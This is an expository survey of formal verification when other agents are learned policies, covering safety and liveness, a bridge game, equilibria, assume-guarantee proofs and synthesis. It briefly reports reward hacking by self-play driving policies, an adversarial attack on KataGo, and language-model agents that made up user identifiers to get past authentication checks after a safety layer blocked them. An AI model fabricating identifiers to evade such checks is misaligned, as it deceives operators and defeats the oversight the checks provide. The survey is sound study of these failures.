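# Verification guarantees when the other agents are learned policies

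## Guarantees, rational players and learned policies

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a precise specification. Engineers routinely use it for hardware and embedded controllers. It is harder to verify systems that share their surroundings with other decision-makers, such as a self-driving car on a road or a bidding program in an auction, because whether they behave correctly depends partly on what the others do. A proof about such a system has to assume something about how the others behave, usually either that they follow a stated rule or that they pursue their own goals rationally.

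Increasingly, the other agents are neural networks that learned their behaviour by trial and error. These networks can play very well, in some games better than any person, and still make mistakes that no rule-following or rational player would make. A proof about the car applies only if it covers the network's actual behaviour.

The *ego system* is the system whose behaviour we want to guarantee, and a *counterpart* is any other agent it interacts with. They act repeatedly with no fixed end, and a *run* is the resulting infinite sequence of states and actions. A *strategy* is a rule that maps the history so far to a next action. A *learned policy* is a trained network that maps what an agent has observed to a probability for each action.

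### The form of a guarantee

Verifiers usually write specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Two typical requirements for a vehicle are "always not crash" and "eventually cross". The first is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. The second is a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. Lamport (1977) introduced both terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

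*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines safety and liveness precisely, treating a property as a set of infinite runs. A property is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning whose continuations all lie outside the set too. "No crash" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a crash can undo it. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in the set. "Eventually cross" is a liveness property because the vehicle may still cross, however long it has waited. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "no crash until the vehicle is across", if the vehicle must eventually cross, is the intersection of "no crash before the crossing" and "eventually cross".

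The difference between safety and liveness matters when the other agents are imperfect. One bad action can permanently violate a safety property. A liveness property can't be violated by any finite series of delays, so no finite observation can show that it has failed. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "cross within 91 steps" is a safety property because a missed deadline is visible at step 91. Driving benchmarks measure progress in this form.

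A *guarantee* is a proved claim that, for every counterpart behaviour in a set C, the ego system's run with that behaviour satisfies a specification φ. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) presents the idea in its simplest form. It defines an assumption about the environment as a non-empty set of environment strategies, and requires the agent to achieve its goal against every one of them. The set must be non-empty because every agent strategy would trivially achieve every goal against an empty set. The paper also rules out assumptions that the environment cannot ensure by itself, such as an assumption that the agent will eventually take a particular action.

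C can contain all strategies, only those that obey some rule, or only those that are rational. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, require φ only on runs in which the counterparts act rationally towards their own objectives. They do this because a human driver or a complex robot is hard to model, and its objectives are often easier to state. C can again be empty, because in some of their games no rational response to the ego strategy exists. A bad strategy then passes the test, and they propose a stricter definition to prevent this.

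A larger C makes the guarantee more valuable but harder to prove. If a counterpart acts randomly, the guarantee must also specify whether φ holds on every possible run or only with some minimum probability. The proof gives no information about how the ego system will behave with a counterpart outside C. The system may perform nearly as well or crash immediately, and determining which requires a further argument.

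### The bridge game

Two vehicles approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. The ego vehicle can GO or WAIT, and the other vehicle can GO or YIELD. Each cell gives the ego vehicle's payoff first.

| | Other: GO | Other: YIELD |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego: GO** | 0, 0 (crash) | 1, 0.5 |
| **Ego: WAIT** | 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In the *simultaneous version*, the vehicles choose at the same moment. In the *commitment version*, the other vehicle knows the ego vehicle's policy before acting.

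If C contains every possible counterpart, WAIT is the only ego choice that rules out a crash, but it can prevent progress. If the vehicles face the same choice again whenever neither moves, two vehicles that always choose WAIT never cross, so safety holds but liveness fails. If C contains only vehicles that yield, GO is also safe and has a higher payoff.

Game theory offers a principled way to shrink C. A *strategy profile* lists one strategy for each agent. An agent's *best response* is a strategy that earns it the most against the others' strategies, and its *regret* is the payoff it loses by not playing a best response. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every agent has zero regret, so no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if agents may randomise.

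The simultaneous bridge game has three equilibria. In (GO, YIELD) the ego vehicle crosses first, and in (WAIT, GO) the other vehicle does. In the third, each vehicle goes with probability 0.6. Going then earns 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and holding back earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, so neither vehicle can do better by changing its strategy, yet they crash in 36% of meetings. Perfect rationality alone therefore does not ensure safety in this game. *Equilibrium checking*, which verifies a property across a game's equilibria, has to deal with this difficulty. Commitment helps a good deal, because once the ego vehicle has committed to GO, the other vehicle earns 0.5 by yielding and 0 by going, so a rational counterpart always yields.

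Real agents are at best nearly rational. An *ε-Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which every agent's regret, averaged over its random choices, is at most ε. The stricter *well-supported ε-equilibrium* requires every action that an agent plays with positive probability to have an expected payoff within ε of the best action's. Suppose the ego vehicle always goes and the other vehicle yields 98% of the time. The other vehicle's expected payoff is 0.49, and it could get 0.5 by always yielding, so its regret is only 0.01 even though one meeting in fifty ends in a crash.

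The *exploitability* of a profile is the largest gain that any one agent could make by deviating. Both *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) and *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) define it this way. Other papers use the word for an average over agents, including *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for learning in games, and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The difference matters when a proof relies on a measured exploitability, because with ten agents, an average of 0.01 is compatible with one agent being able to gain 0.1 by deviating.

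### What training produces

In *self-play*, the method behind many of the strongest game-playing and driving policies, a network controls all the agents in a simulation and learns from the rewards they collect. Like other trained networks, it is not given the set C. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used this method to train a small network of about 50,000 parameters on scenes from real traffic, controlling up to 64 vehicles at a time. Ten times a second, the network turned what was visible from one vehicle into probabilities for 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, and the simulator drew an action from them. A vehicle received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 for each departure from the road. The learning algorithm raised the probabilities of actions that had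 led to higher rewards. On 10,000 unseen scenes, an average of 99.81% of vehicles reached their destinations, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

Training produces a policy that earns a high average reward in the kinds of situation, and with the partners, that it encountered during training. The policy can fall outside C because its reward is high only on average, because the situation or the partners differ from those in training, or because of the choice of reward.

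A policy that does well on average can still make *residual errors*, and at some point more training of the same kind stops removing them. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a driving policy trained with 100 billion steps of self-play and tested it on the 1,000 most interactive tasks of a benchmark, in eight kinds of traffic. The policy completed 68.4% of the runs, caused a collision in 3.8% and ran out of time in 23.1%, typically because it kept yielding or sat in a deadlock. Another billion steps of ordinary self-play fixed 30% of the collisions it had caused but only 4.9% of the timeouts. Unfamiliar traffic explains some of the failures but probably not most of them, because the policy scored 60.6 out of 100 among vehicles that ran the same network in the same driving style, hardly better than its mean of 58.5 over all eight kinds of traffic. A method that went back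 to earlier points in the failed runs and retried them in other driving styles fixed 45.9% of the timeouts. If a proof that the ego vehicle eventually crosses assumes that counterparts take their turn when they have one, it would not cover counterparts that run this policy.

Learned policies can also fail in *untrained situations*. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares a driving network that learned by imitating demonstrations with one that learned through self-play. When the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, the self-play network slowed down and steered around it. The imitation network had never learned to do this because the moments before such a stop are rare in its training data. Self-play covers more situations but not all of them, and a determined opponent can find the ones it misses. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes an attack on KataGo, a Go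 program, at a setting well above superhuman strength. The attacking network was trained with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 91% of its games. It steered play into a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid the recapture, although KataGo had trained under those rules. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out that even without an attacker, a mismatch between training and testing environments can be enough to make an agent fail.

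A policy can also be very good at pursuing an objective other than the modelled one. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) traced failures of their driving policies to a missing incentive to stop at stop signs and to reward hacking at traffic lights, where the policies collected reward in a way the designers had not intended. The reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used has a similar loophole. Vehicles in their simulator carry on after a collision, so one that hits another vehicle once and then reaches its destination earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, more than the zero it would earn by standing still. In the bridge game, suppose that the other vehicle's designers blame every crash on the ego vehicle and give their own vehicle 0.6 for a crash instead of 0. GO then beats YIELD by 0.6 to 0.5 if the ego vehicle goes and by 1 to 0.25 if it yields. The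 other vehicle goes every time and has no regret by its own payoffs, but the verifier's model of those payoffs is wrong.

Qian, Storkey and He (2026) combine errors, new situations and changed rewards in one inequality in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They call an action perfectly rational if it maximises the true long-run value in the environment where the agent is deployed. The expected rational value risk is how far the value of the actions taken falls short of that maximum, summed over an episode of H steps and averaged over the states the policy reaches. The empirical risk is the same sum averaged over T training episodes, and the *rational risk gap* is the difference between the two risks.

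They split the gap into an extrinsic part and an intrinsic part. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training and deployment environments. Its bound grows with H times the distance between the two starting-state distributions, and with H² times the distance between the two transition rules, which determine how each state follows from the last. The intrinsic part comes from the learning itself. Its bound depends on the number of actions and on how rich a class of value functions the algorithm can represent, plus a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√T. Only this sampling term disappears with unlimited training. If the deployment reward differs from the training reward by up to φ per step, the bound on the whole gap rises by H(H+1)φ.

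Their experiments used two small grid worlds, Taxi and Cliff Walking. They replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training but not in deployment, and the gap grew with the share replaced. At the best strength they tried, a penalty on large network weights cut the gap from about 35 to 15 in Taxi and from about 207 to 150 in Cliff Walking.

The result is suggestive for a verifier, but it does not show that a policy belongs to C. The gap compares deployment with training, so a policy that is equally irrational in both has a gap of zero. The gap also measures average lost value, while a guarantee usually depends on what the counterpart does at a particular moment. Finally, the theory covers a single agent. Other agents can enter it only as part of the transition rule, so every change of partner counts as a change of environment.

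### Conventions learned with different partners

Policies that are optimal against their training partners can still fail with new ones. For example, two separate self-play runs of the simultaneous bridge game might settle on different conventions, (GO, YIELD) in run A and (WAIT, GO) in run B. Both are Nash equilibria, so each vehicle's regret was zero when training ended. If the ego vehicle from run A then meets the other vehicle from run B, both go and they crash every time. In the opposite pairing, both hold back and get 0.25 each. If each run is equally likely to settle on either convention, a quarter of the pairings between separate runs crash and a quarter stall.

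Regret is a property of the profile, and the profile has changed. Neither network has made an error, encountered an unusual road or pursued the wrong payoff. In the pair that crashes, each vehicle could gain 0.5 by giving way, so exploitability has risen from 0 to 0.5 even though no weights have changed. A certificate of zero regret from training therefore covers a policy's performance only with its own training partner, not with the partners of other policies.

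Chess and Go do not have this problem. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that all optimal policies are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In its contrasting example, which is close to the bridge, robots that learn through self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right will crash half the time when they come from independent runs. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) likewise found self-play converging on several incompatible conventions in the same game. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gave the name *zero-shot coordination* to the task of building agents that cooperate with partners they have never met.

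Pairing policies from different training runs measures the size of the effect. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, report such scores for Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, policies from plain self-play scored 172 with their training partners and 36 with partners from other runs. On another, the score fell from 145 to −81. Language models that wrote their policies as programs, with instructions to coordinate with independently produced partners, came close to closing the gap, although they could test the programs only against themselves. On the first of those layouts, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with its own partner and 196 across runs. Results were less consistent elsewhere, and on one layout Claude Opus 5 fell from 209 to 120. Chirra and colleagues also caution that agreement between runs of one method is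 necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers.

On real roads, many of the unfamiliar agents a policy meets are people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that are effective but alien to human drivers. When they added 30 minutes of human demonstrations to the training, the resulting policies coordinated with recorded human driving that was not in their training data.

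In the commitment version of the bridge game, the counterpart knows the ego vehicle's policy, so it has no convention to guess. But this can avoid these problems only if the counterpart has learned to use that knowledge. A network trained in the simultaneous game has no input for the ego vehicle's policy. A network trained in the commitment version with an ego vehicle that always waited has never needed to respond to a committed GO, so we can't predict how it would respond to one.

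## Assume-guarantee proofs

A standard engineering method for choosing the set C long predates learned driving policies. Engineers write down what a component needs from its surroundings, prove that the component works whenever those needs are met, and prove separately that the surroundings meet them. A component's *contract* consists of its assumptions and what it guarantees when they hold. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* derives facts about a whole system from the contracts of its parts.

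The simplest rule involves two components, M1 and M2, a property P that the whole system should have, and an assumption A about how M2 behaves. It has two premises:

- Whenever M1 is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P.
- M2 satisfies A, whatever it runs alongside.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) write the premises of the rule as ⟨A, M1, P⟩ and ⟨true, M2, A⟩. The first premise means that every run involving M1 that satisfies A also satisfies P. The second means that every run involving M2 satisfies A. Every run of M1 and M2 together therefore satisfies A by the second premise, and so satisfies P by the first.

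Here C is the set of all counterparts that satisfy A. The first premise is the guarantee, and the second is that M2 belongs to C. In the bridge game, let M1 be an ego vehicle that always goes, let A be "the other vehicle always yields" and let P be "no crash". The payoff table is enough to establish the first premise, but establishing the second requires knowledge of the other vehicle.

The rule's main advantage is that it saves work, because A is usually much simpler than M2. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, used a version of it to check whether a voter has a strategy that protects her from punishment by a coercer unless she votes for a particular candidate. With five voters, the full model had 6.4 million states and the check exceeded its two-hour limit. They replaced the coercer with a simplified one that waits only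 for this voter's report and may treat the others in any way. This reduced the model to about 55,000 states, and the check took eight seconds. Neither method could handle seven voters.

### When each component relies on the other

Often neither component can do its job unless the other does. *A Logical View of Composition* points out that it is unsound to conclude that M1 and M2 together satisfy G1 and G2 just because M1 satisfies G1 whenever M2 satisfies G2, and M2 satisfies G2 whenever M1 satisfies G1. If G1 and G2 both fail, both premises are still true, because each covers only the case where the other component does its part. The rule is unsound in this form, but versions of the principle go back to the early 1980s. *A Logical View of Composition* credits it to Misra and Chandy, Pnueli, Stark, and Abadi and Lamport, and Mikulski and colleagues also trace the wider method to a 1983 paper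 by Jones on the design of parallel programs.

Induction over time makes the rule sound for safety properties. Suppose the two vehicles meet at the bridge repeatedly. In the first meeting, the ego vehicle goes and the other yields. After that, each vehicle does what the other did in the previous meeting. Let G1 be "the ego vehicle goes in odd-numbered meetings and yields in even-numbered ones", and let G2 be "the other vehicle goes in even-numbered meetings and yields in odd-numbered ones".

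If G2 has held through meeting n, then G1 holds through meeting n + 1, because the ego vehicle copies a correct move. The same is true with G1 and G2 swapped. Both hold in meeting 1, since the programs fix the opening moves. By induction, both hold in every meeting, so the vehicles never crash. Extending the result from every finite number of meetings to the whole infinite run requires G1 and G2 to be safety properties. If a safety property fails, it must fail for the first time in some meeting, and the induction rules this out.

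The same argument doesn't work for a liveness property, which has no first moment of failure. Suppose each vehicle is programmed to wait until the other has crossed. Each will eventually cross if the other does, so both premises of the circular rule are true, yet both vehicles wait forever. The driving policy that Wei and colleagues tested often timed out in much the same way.

In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) treated safety and liveness properties differently. Their rules for safety use induction on the number of messages the processes have sent. Their liveness proofs resemble proofs that a program terminates, which typically find a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever. For vehicles queuing at a bridge, this quantity could be the number of vehicles still ahead. Each vehicle then relies only on those in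 front of it, so the reasoning is not circular.

*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) writes a contract as "E implies M", where E is what the system assumes of its environment and M is what the system guarantees. Abadi and Lamport later found this too weak. Suppose the ego vehicle causes a crash in meeting 3 and the other vehicle violates E in meeting 10. E is false over the whole run, so "E implies M" is true and the ego vehicle has formally met its specification. *Conjoining Specifications* therefore requires M to remain true at least one step longer than E, which the induction also needs.

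Their work also shows how little an assumption may need to contain. In an example from *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, two processes hold numbers a and b, and the proof for the first process assumes only that b does not change while a is larger. However, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, Namjoshi and Trefler showed that several sound circular rules are incomplete. Some true properties of a system have no proof under these rules, so a failed proof attempt is weak evidence that the system is faulty. Namjoshi and Trefler also gave a new rule that is complete.

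### What a learned counterpart breaks

When M2 is a learned policy, the first premise of the basic rule still holds, because it concerns only M1 and A. The conclusion no longer follows, because nobody has established that M2 satisfies A. Programmers can write a conventional component to satisfy A as part of its specification. Training instead raises a policy's average reward, so it discourages violations of A only to the extent that they reduce reward.

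Policies that choose actions at random pose a further difficulty. The usual final layer of such a network gives every available action a probability above zero, so the policy will sometimes take an action that A forbids. The vehicle from the previous section that yields 98% of the time has a 2% chance of breaking "always yields" in each meeting. If the meetings are independent, its chance of breaking the assumption at least once in n meetings is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 64% for 50 meetings and 98% for 200. Its regret stays at 0.01. A contract can instead require A to hold only with a stated probability, but this gives a weaker conclusion.

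Circular proofs can fail more severely. Suppose a network controls one of the two copying vehicles and copies correctly in 98% of meetings. Eventually it goes when it should yield, and the vehicles crash. Each then copies the other's GO, so they crash at every meeting until the network makes another error. If the network instead yields when it should go, neither vehicle moves, and each then copies the other's yield, so they stall. The ego vehicle meets its contract throughout, because the contract requires nothing more of it after the other vehicle's first error.

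### Behaviour after a broken assumption

A statement of the form "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false, and is then called *vacuously* true. This matters in *reactive synthesis*, where a tool constructs a program from its specification, because the tool can exploit any freedom the specification leaves. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, a synthesised controller may stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification.

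A synthesised system may even force the environment to violate its assumptions. In another of their examples, the environment must keep sending requests forever but may not repeat a request before the system grants it, and the system must grant every request at the next step. If the system never grants anything, the environment has to break one of these assumptions, which satisfies the system's specification. This problem could be worse when the environment is a learned policy. The attack on KataGo showed that an opponent can steer even a superhuman network into positions where it blunders, so a synthesised system may easily push a network outside its assumptions.

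Bloem and colleagues argue that a system should be correct when the assumptions hold, satisfy its guarantees as well as possible after a violation, keep trying when success depends on a helpful environment, and let the environment meet its assumptions where possible. Standard synthesis achieves only the first of these goals. One widely used alternative requires the system's safety guarantees to hold at least as long as the environment's safety assumptions do, much like Abadi and Lamport's repair. This prevents the trick with the requests unless the system only has to grant each request *eventually*.

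The most relevant methods for learned counterparts tolerate a limited number of errors. A *k-resilient* system still satisfies its guarantees if at most k violations of the safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. In the bridge example, an ego vehicle that counted meetings instead of copying would satisfy the same contract and recover by the next meeting. If errors are independent and occur in 2% of meetings, ten meetings contain at least one error 18% of the time but two or more only 1.6% of the time, so tolerating a single error can help a good deal. Real errors may cluster, though, because one mistake can lead a network into situations that were rare in its training.

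Other methods compare how badly the system and its environment fail. *Robust synthesis* requires the number of time steps in which the system breaks its guarantees to be at most proportional to the number in which the environment breaks its assumptions. This works for safety properties but not for liveness properties, whose violations can't be counted in time steps.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks systems by what they can enforce alone and what they can achieve with the environment's help. One useful level requires that, from every point the system can reach, some continuation satisfies both the assumptions and the guarantees. The synthesis procedure builds a system that operates at the highest achievable level and moves to a higher one if the environment's behaviour allows it. The procedure's worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the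 length of the specification, as in standard synthesis.

These methods limit how long the effects of a single error last, but none of them can restore a guarantee that depended on the assumption. If the ego vehicle has committed to GO and the other vehicle also goes, the crash happens before a better response is possible.

### Computing the weakest assumption

If a network might not satisfy A, A may be stronger than necessary. A verifier can try to compute the *weakest assumption*, the one that admits every counterpart with which M1 is safe. This makes C as large as possible for a given ego system and property. For an ego vehicle that goes in odd-numbered meetings and waits in even-numbered ones, the weakest assumption that rules out crashes is that the other vehicle yields in odd-numbered meetings, and it can do anything in the rest.

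Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the line. A conventional controller then chooses to turn left, turn right or go straight. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. M1 is the controller and a model of the plane's motion, and M2 is the network and the camera. The rule applies to M2 just as it does to another driver, even though M2 is part of the same aircraft and has no goals of its own.

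The algorithm lets the network's estimates take any value and marks every state in which the plane has broken a requirement as a failure. It then works backwards, also marking any state that leads to failure through a step the network can't influence, such as the plane's own movement. Deleting the marked states leaves a small automaton that accepts only safe sequences.

With three bands of position and three of heading, M1 had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 bands of position (303 possible estimates), M1 had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and computing the assumption took 82 seconds. The analysis also identified harmless errors. When the plane is near the right edge and pointing right, three of the nine coarse estimates are safe, although two are wrong, because all three make the controller turn left. The industrial partner used such conditions to help work out requirements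 for the network.

The weakest assumption that guarantees safety depends on what the assumption can refer to. If it can refer to both the aircraft's true position and the perception system's estimates, the perception system satisfies it if and only if the whole system is safe. In operation, the aircraft has only the estimates. An assumption about the estimates alone has to be stricter, and for some systems no sequence of estimates is enough to ensure safety.

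The second premise remains the obstacle. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check that the network satisfies the assumption infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the outside conditions precisely. Instead, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. In the resulting model, when the plane was in the left band, the network placed it in the centre band 68% of the time. They then calculated that the probability of the estimates breaking the assumption at some point approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. They propose using the assumption as a monitor during operation, which would keep the plane safe by aborting whenever the network's estimates fall outside C.

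Earlier, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) tried to prove part of the second premise in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. They grouped inputs on which a network gave the same known answer and used a solver to check that the answer was the same throughout the surrounding region. For the networks in a drone collision-avoidance system, they verified 125 regions in which the advice never changed and 52 in which the network never gave one particular wrong answer. A contract built from these regions covers only inputs inside them.

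### Verifying the network itself

A verifier who has the network's weights can drop A and analyse the network directly, in which case C has a single member. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, do this for systems of several networks with memory in an environment that can respond in more than one way. The networks' outputs are piecewise linear, so each step becomes a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no choices. A fast method computes a range guaranteed to contain each value. If the range is too wide to settle the question, a slower solver works with the exact constraints. Their method can decide any property over a fixed number of steps. They prove that no method can always decide properties of endless runs, but theirs succeeds in some cases, for example by finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves.

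The systems tested are small. The multi-agent test had two or four agents that must move to landmarks without colliding, each controlled by a network with 16 recurrent neurons. Each time bound in the properties was at most nine steps, and verification time grew almost exponentially with that bound. The driving policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained is a much larger network, and nine steps would cover less than a second of its driving. The proofs also apply to simplified physics, because the method replaces curved functions in the environment with straight-line approximations.

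*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) presents a tool that handles larger numbers of agents by following only the actions the trained networks choose. At each state, the tool queries the network whose turn it is and adds only the states that the chosen action can lead to. It then calculates the exact probability of an event. In a simple game in which agents choose between two slot machines, this worked for over 100 agents, while conventional checking, which considers every possible action, stopped at 23 agents and 100 million states. In a game where three agents collect coins on a four-by-four grid, the tool found a 36% probability of collision in 47 seconds. It timed out after 24 hours on a full Pokémon battle between two agents, though it could analyse the final stages.

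The tool treats a randomised policy as if it always took its most probable action, which is a serious limitation for safety. It would analyse a vehicle that yields 98% of the time as one that always yields, and report a crash probability of zero against an ego vehicle that always goes, when the true probability is 2% per meeting. The proof would be correct for the policy analysed, but that policy is in C and the real one is not.

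Retraining invalidates a direct proof because it produces a new network. Even a small change in the weights can reverse a choice between two actions that the old network scored almost equally, and the old proof doesn't bound how many choices have changed. The new network may violate the requirement even if it performs the same task. Hosseini and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes to balance a pole on a cart. They proved that one would keep it balanced forever and that another violated every version of the requirement. For the third, two of the four checks timed out.

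Retraining the network invalidates less of an assume-guarantee proof. The first premise doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds, and engineers only need to repeat the check that the network satisfies A. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu conclude that engineers can verify a fixed component once, at design time, but if the component keeps learning, they must verify it during operation. When the counterpart belongs to another company, the ego system's designers may not have its weights or know when they change.

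### Contracts for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses a sequence of actions, such as searching a database or issuing a refund. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. Proofs before deployment exist only for finite workflows that the designers fix in advance. One tool, AgentProof, checks workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, and 55% of the 18 workflows in its evaluation failed a policy on human approval. Most deployed agents plan as they go, so there is no finished workflow to check.

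AgentVerify and AgentProof do use contracts. They specify memory, tool use and human approval separately and then combine the results, so engineers can recheck one part without redoing the rest. AgentVerify also treats the language model as a source of arbitrary outputs inside a conventional state machine. The second premise, that the model satisfies the assumption, then holds for every model because the assumption excludes no outputs. But the guarantee can cover only what the state machine enforces, such as the order of tool calls.

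Writing the contract is error-prone. On one benchmark that the survey cites, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems from English into a formal language had valid syntax 96% of the time but the right meaning only 25% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34%. Newer models may do better, but a proof from a mistranslated assumption still describes the wrong set C, and the verifier's output doesn't show the error.

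In their review, Dantas and colleagues list verification of several interacting agents as an open problem, because checking agents one at a time can miss collusion, cascading failures and misplaced trust between them. Of seven verification and enforcement systems they compare, only AgentProof covers multi-agent safety, and only in part. One study in the review checked a language model's task assignments for several robots against collision and ordering constraints, but this verifies a joint plan before the robots act on it.

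The survey also describes an experiment in which a contract's unstated assumption proved false. A safety layer blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of customer-service agents, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the layer blocked a direct route, the agents often made up user identifiers to get past the authentication checks. This is a single study of two fairly small open-weight models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain. But the problem is general, because rules about which tool an agent may call, and when, rely on the agent supplying genuine identifiers, and none of the seven systems fully checks this.

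## Synthesis against rational agents

An assume-guarantee proof requires a description of how the counterparts will behave, but their goals are often easier to describe. *Rational synthesis* takes the goals of the ego system and of each counterpart as input and builds an ego system that meets its specification as long as the counterparts pursue their goals rationally.

Synthesis against rational agents grew out of ordinary *synthesis*, the automatic construction of a system from its specification. Alonzo Church first posed the problem, and Pnueli and Rosner gave it its modern form, in which the specification is a temporal-logic formula. The system controls some variables and its environment controls the rest. The algorithm looks for a *winning strategy*, which satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. In this setting, C contains every possible counterpart, so a winning strategy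 works with any learned policy.

*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Brenguier, Clemente et al., 2015) calls a fully hostile environment a "bold abstraction", because most environments have goals of their own besides making the system fail. The abstraction is sound, but it often leaves no solution. Suppose the ego vehicle must never crash and must eventually cross, and the vehicles replay the simultaneous bridge game whenever neither moves. If the ego vehicle goes after, say, five rounds of mutual waiting, a counterpart that yields five times and then goes will crash into it. If the ego vehicle never goes before the other has crossed, a counterpart that always yields will keep both waiting forever. So the ego vehicle has no winning strategy. But both counterparts do badly by their own payoffs, and a rational one would behave differently.

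### Proposing an equilibrium

Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, introduced the problem with the example of a file-sharing network in which two agents decide at each step whether to upload and whether to download. A download succeeds only if the other agent uploads at the same step. Each agent wants to download successfully infinitely often and gains nothing by uploading. Agent 0, the ego system, has no winning strategy, because Agent 1 might never upload.

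Suppose Agent 0 announces that it will play tit for tat. It tries to download at every step, uploads at the first step, and after that uploads exactly when Agent 1 uploaded at the previous step. Agent 0 then uploads infinitely often if and only if Agent 1 does. Agent 1 can therefore achieve its goal only by uploading infinitely often, which also achieves Agent 0's goal.

In general, the input is a formula φ₀ for the system and formulas φ₁, …, φₙ for the other agents. A solution is a strategy profile (π₀, …, πₙ) that meets two conditions:

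- If every agent follows its strategy, the run satisfies φ₀.
- With π₀ fixed, the strategies π₁, …, πₙ are an equilibrium among the other agents.

The equilibrium condition doesn't apply to the ego system, because its designer can make it follow π₀ even where another strategy would serve it better. The other agents respond to π₀, as in the commitment version of the bridge game. An agent's payoff is 1 if its formula holds and 0 if not.

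This form of the problem is *cooperative*, because the designer proposes strategies to the other agents and relies on them to follow the proposal. Fisman and colleagues compare the proposal to a published technical standard. A programmer who implements a standard tends to assume that other programs implement it too, and if the standard is an equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from it. The comparison suits handwritten programs, but training a policy by self-play involves no such proposal, so the policy would match one only by coincidence.

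### Succeeding in every equilibrium

In *Synthesis with rational environments*, Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016) argue that the cooperative form is often too optimistic. The other agents may prefer a different equilibrium that is just as good for them, and the designer may have no way to communicate with them. In the *non-cooperative* form, the algorithm returns only π₀, and φ₀ must hold in every equilibrium the others could play in response.

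The two forms differ when the other agents have more than one rational response. Suppose the ego vehicle is queuing behind vehicle A at one end of the bridge, vehicle B is at the other end, and A and B play the simultaneous bridge game. If the ego vehicle can meet its deadline only if A crosses first, the cooperative form has a solution, because the designer can propose that A goes and B yields. The non-cooperative form has none, because B going and A yielding is also an equilibrium. If the ego vehicle only needs A and B to avoid a crash that blocks the bridge, both of these equilibria are acceptable.

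However, A and B also have the randomised equilibrium, in which they crash in 36% of meetings. The standard definitions of rational synthesis exclude it because they allow only deterministic strategies. A non-cooperative proof could therefore guarantee a clear bridge, even though two learned policies with no regret could settle on the randomised equilibrium and block the bridge in 36% of meetings.

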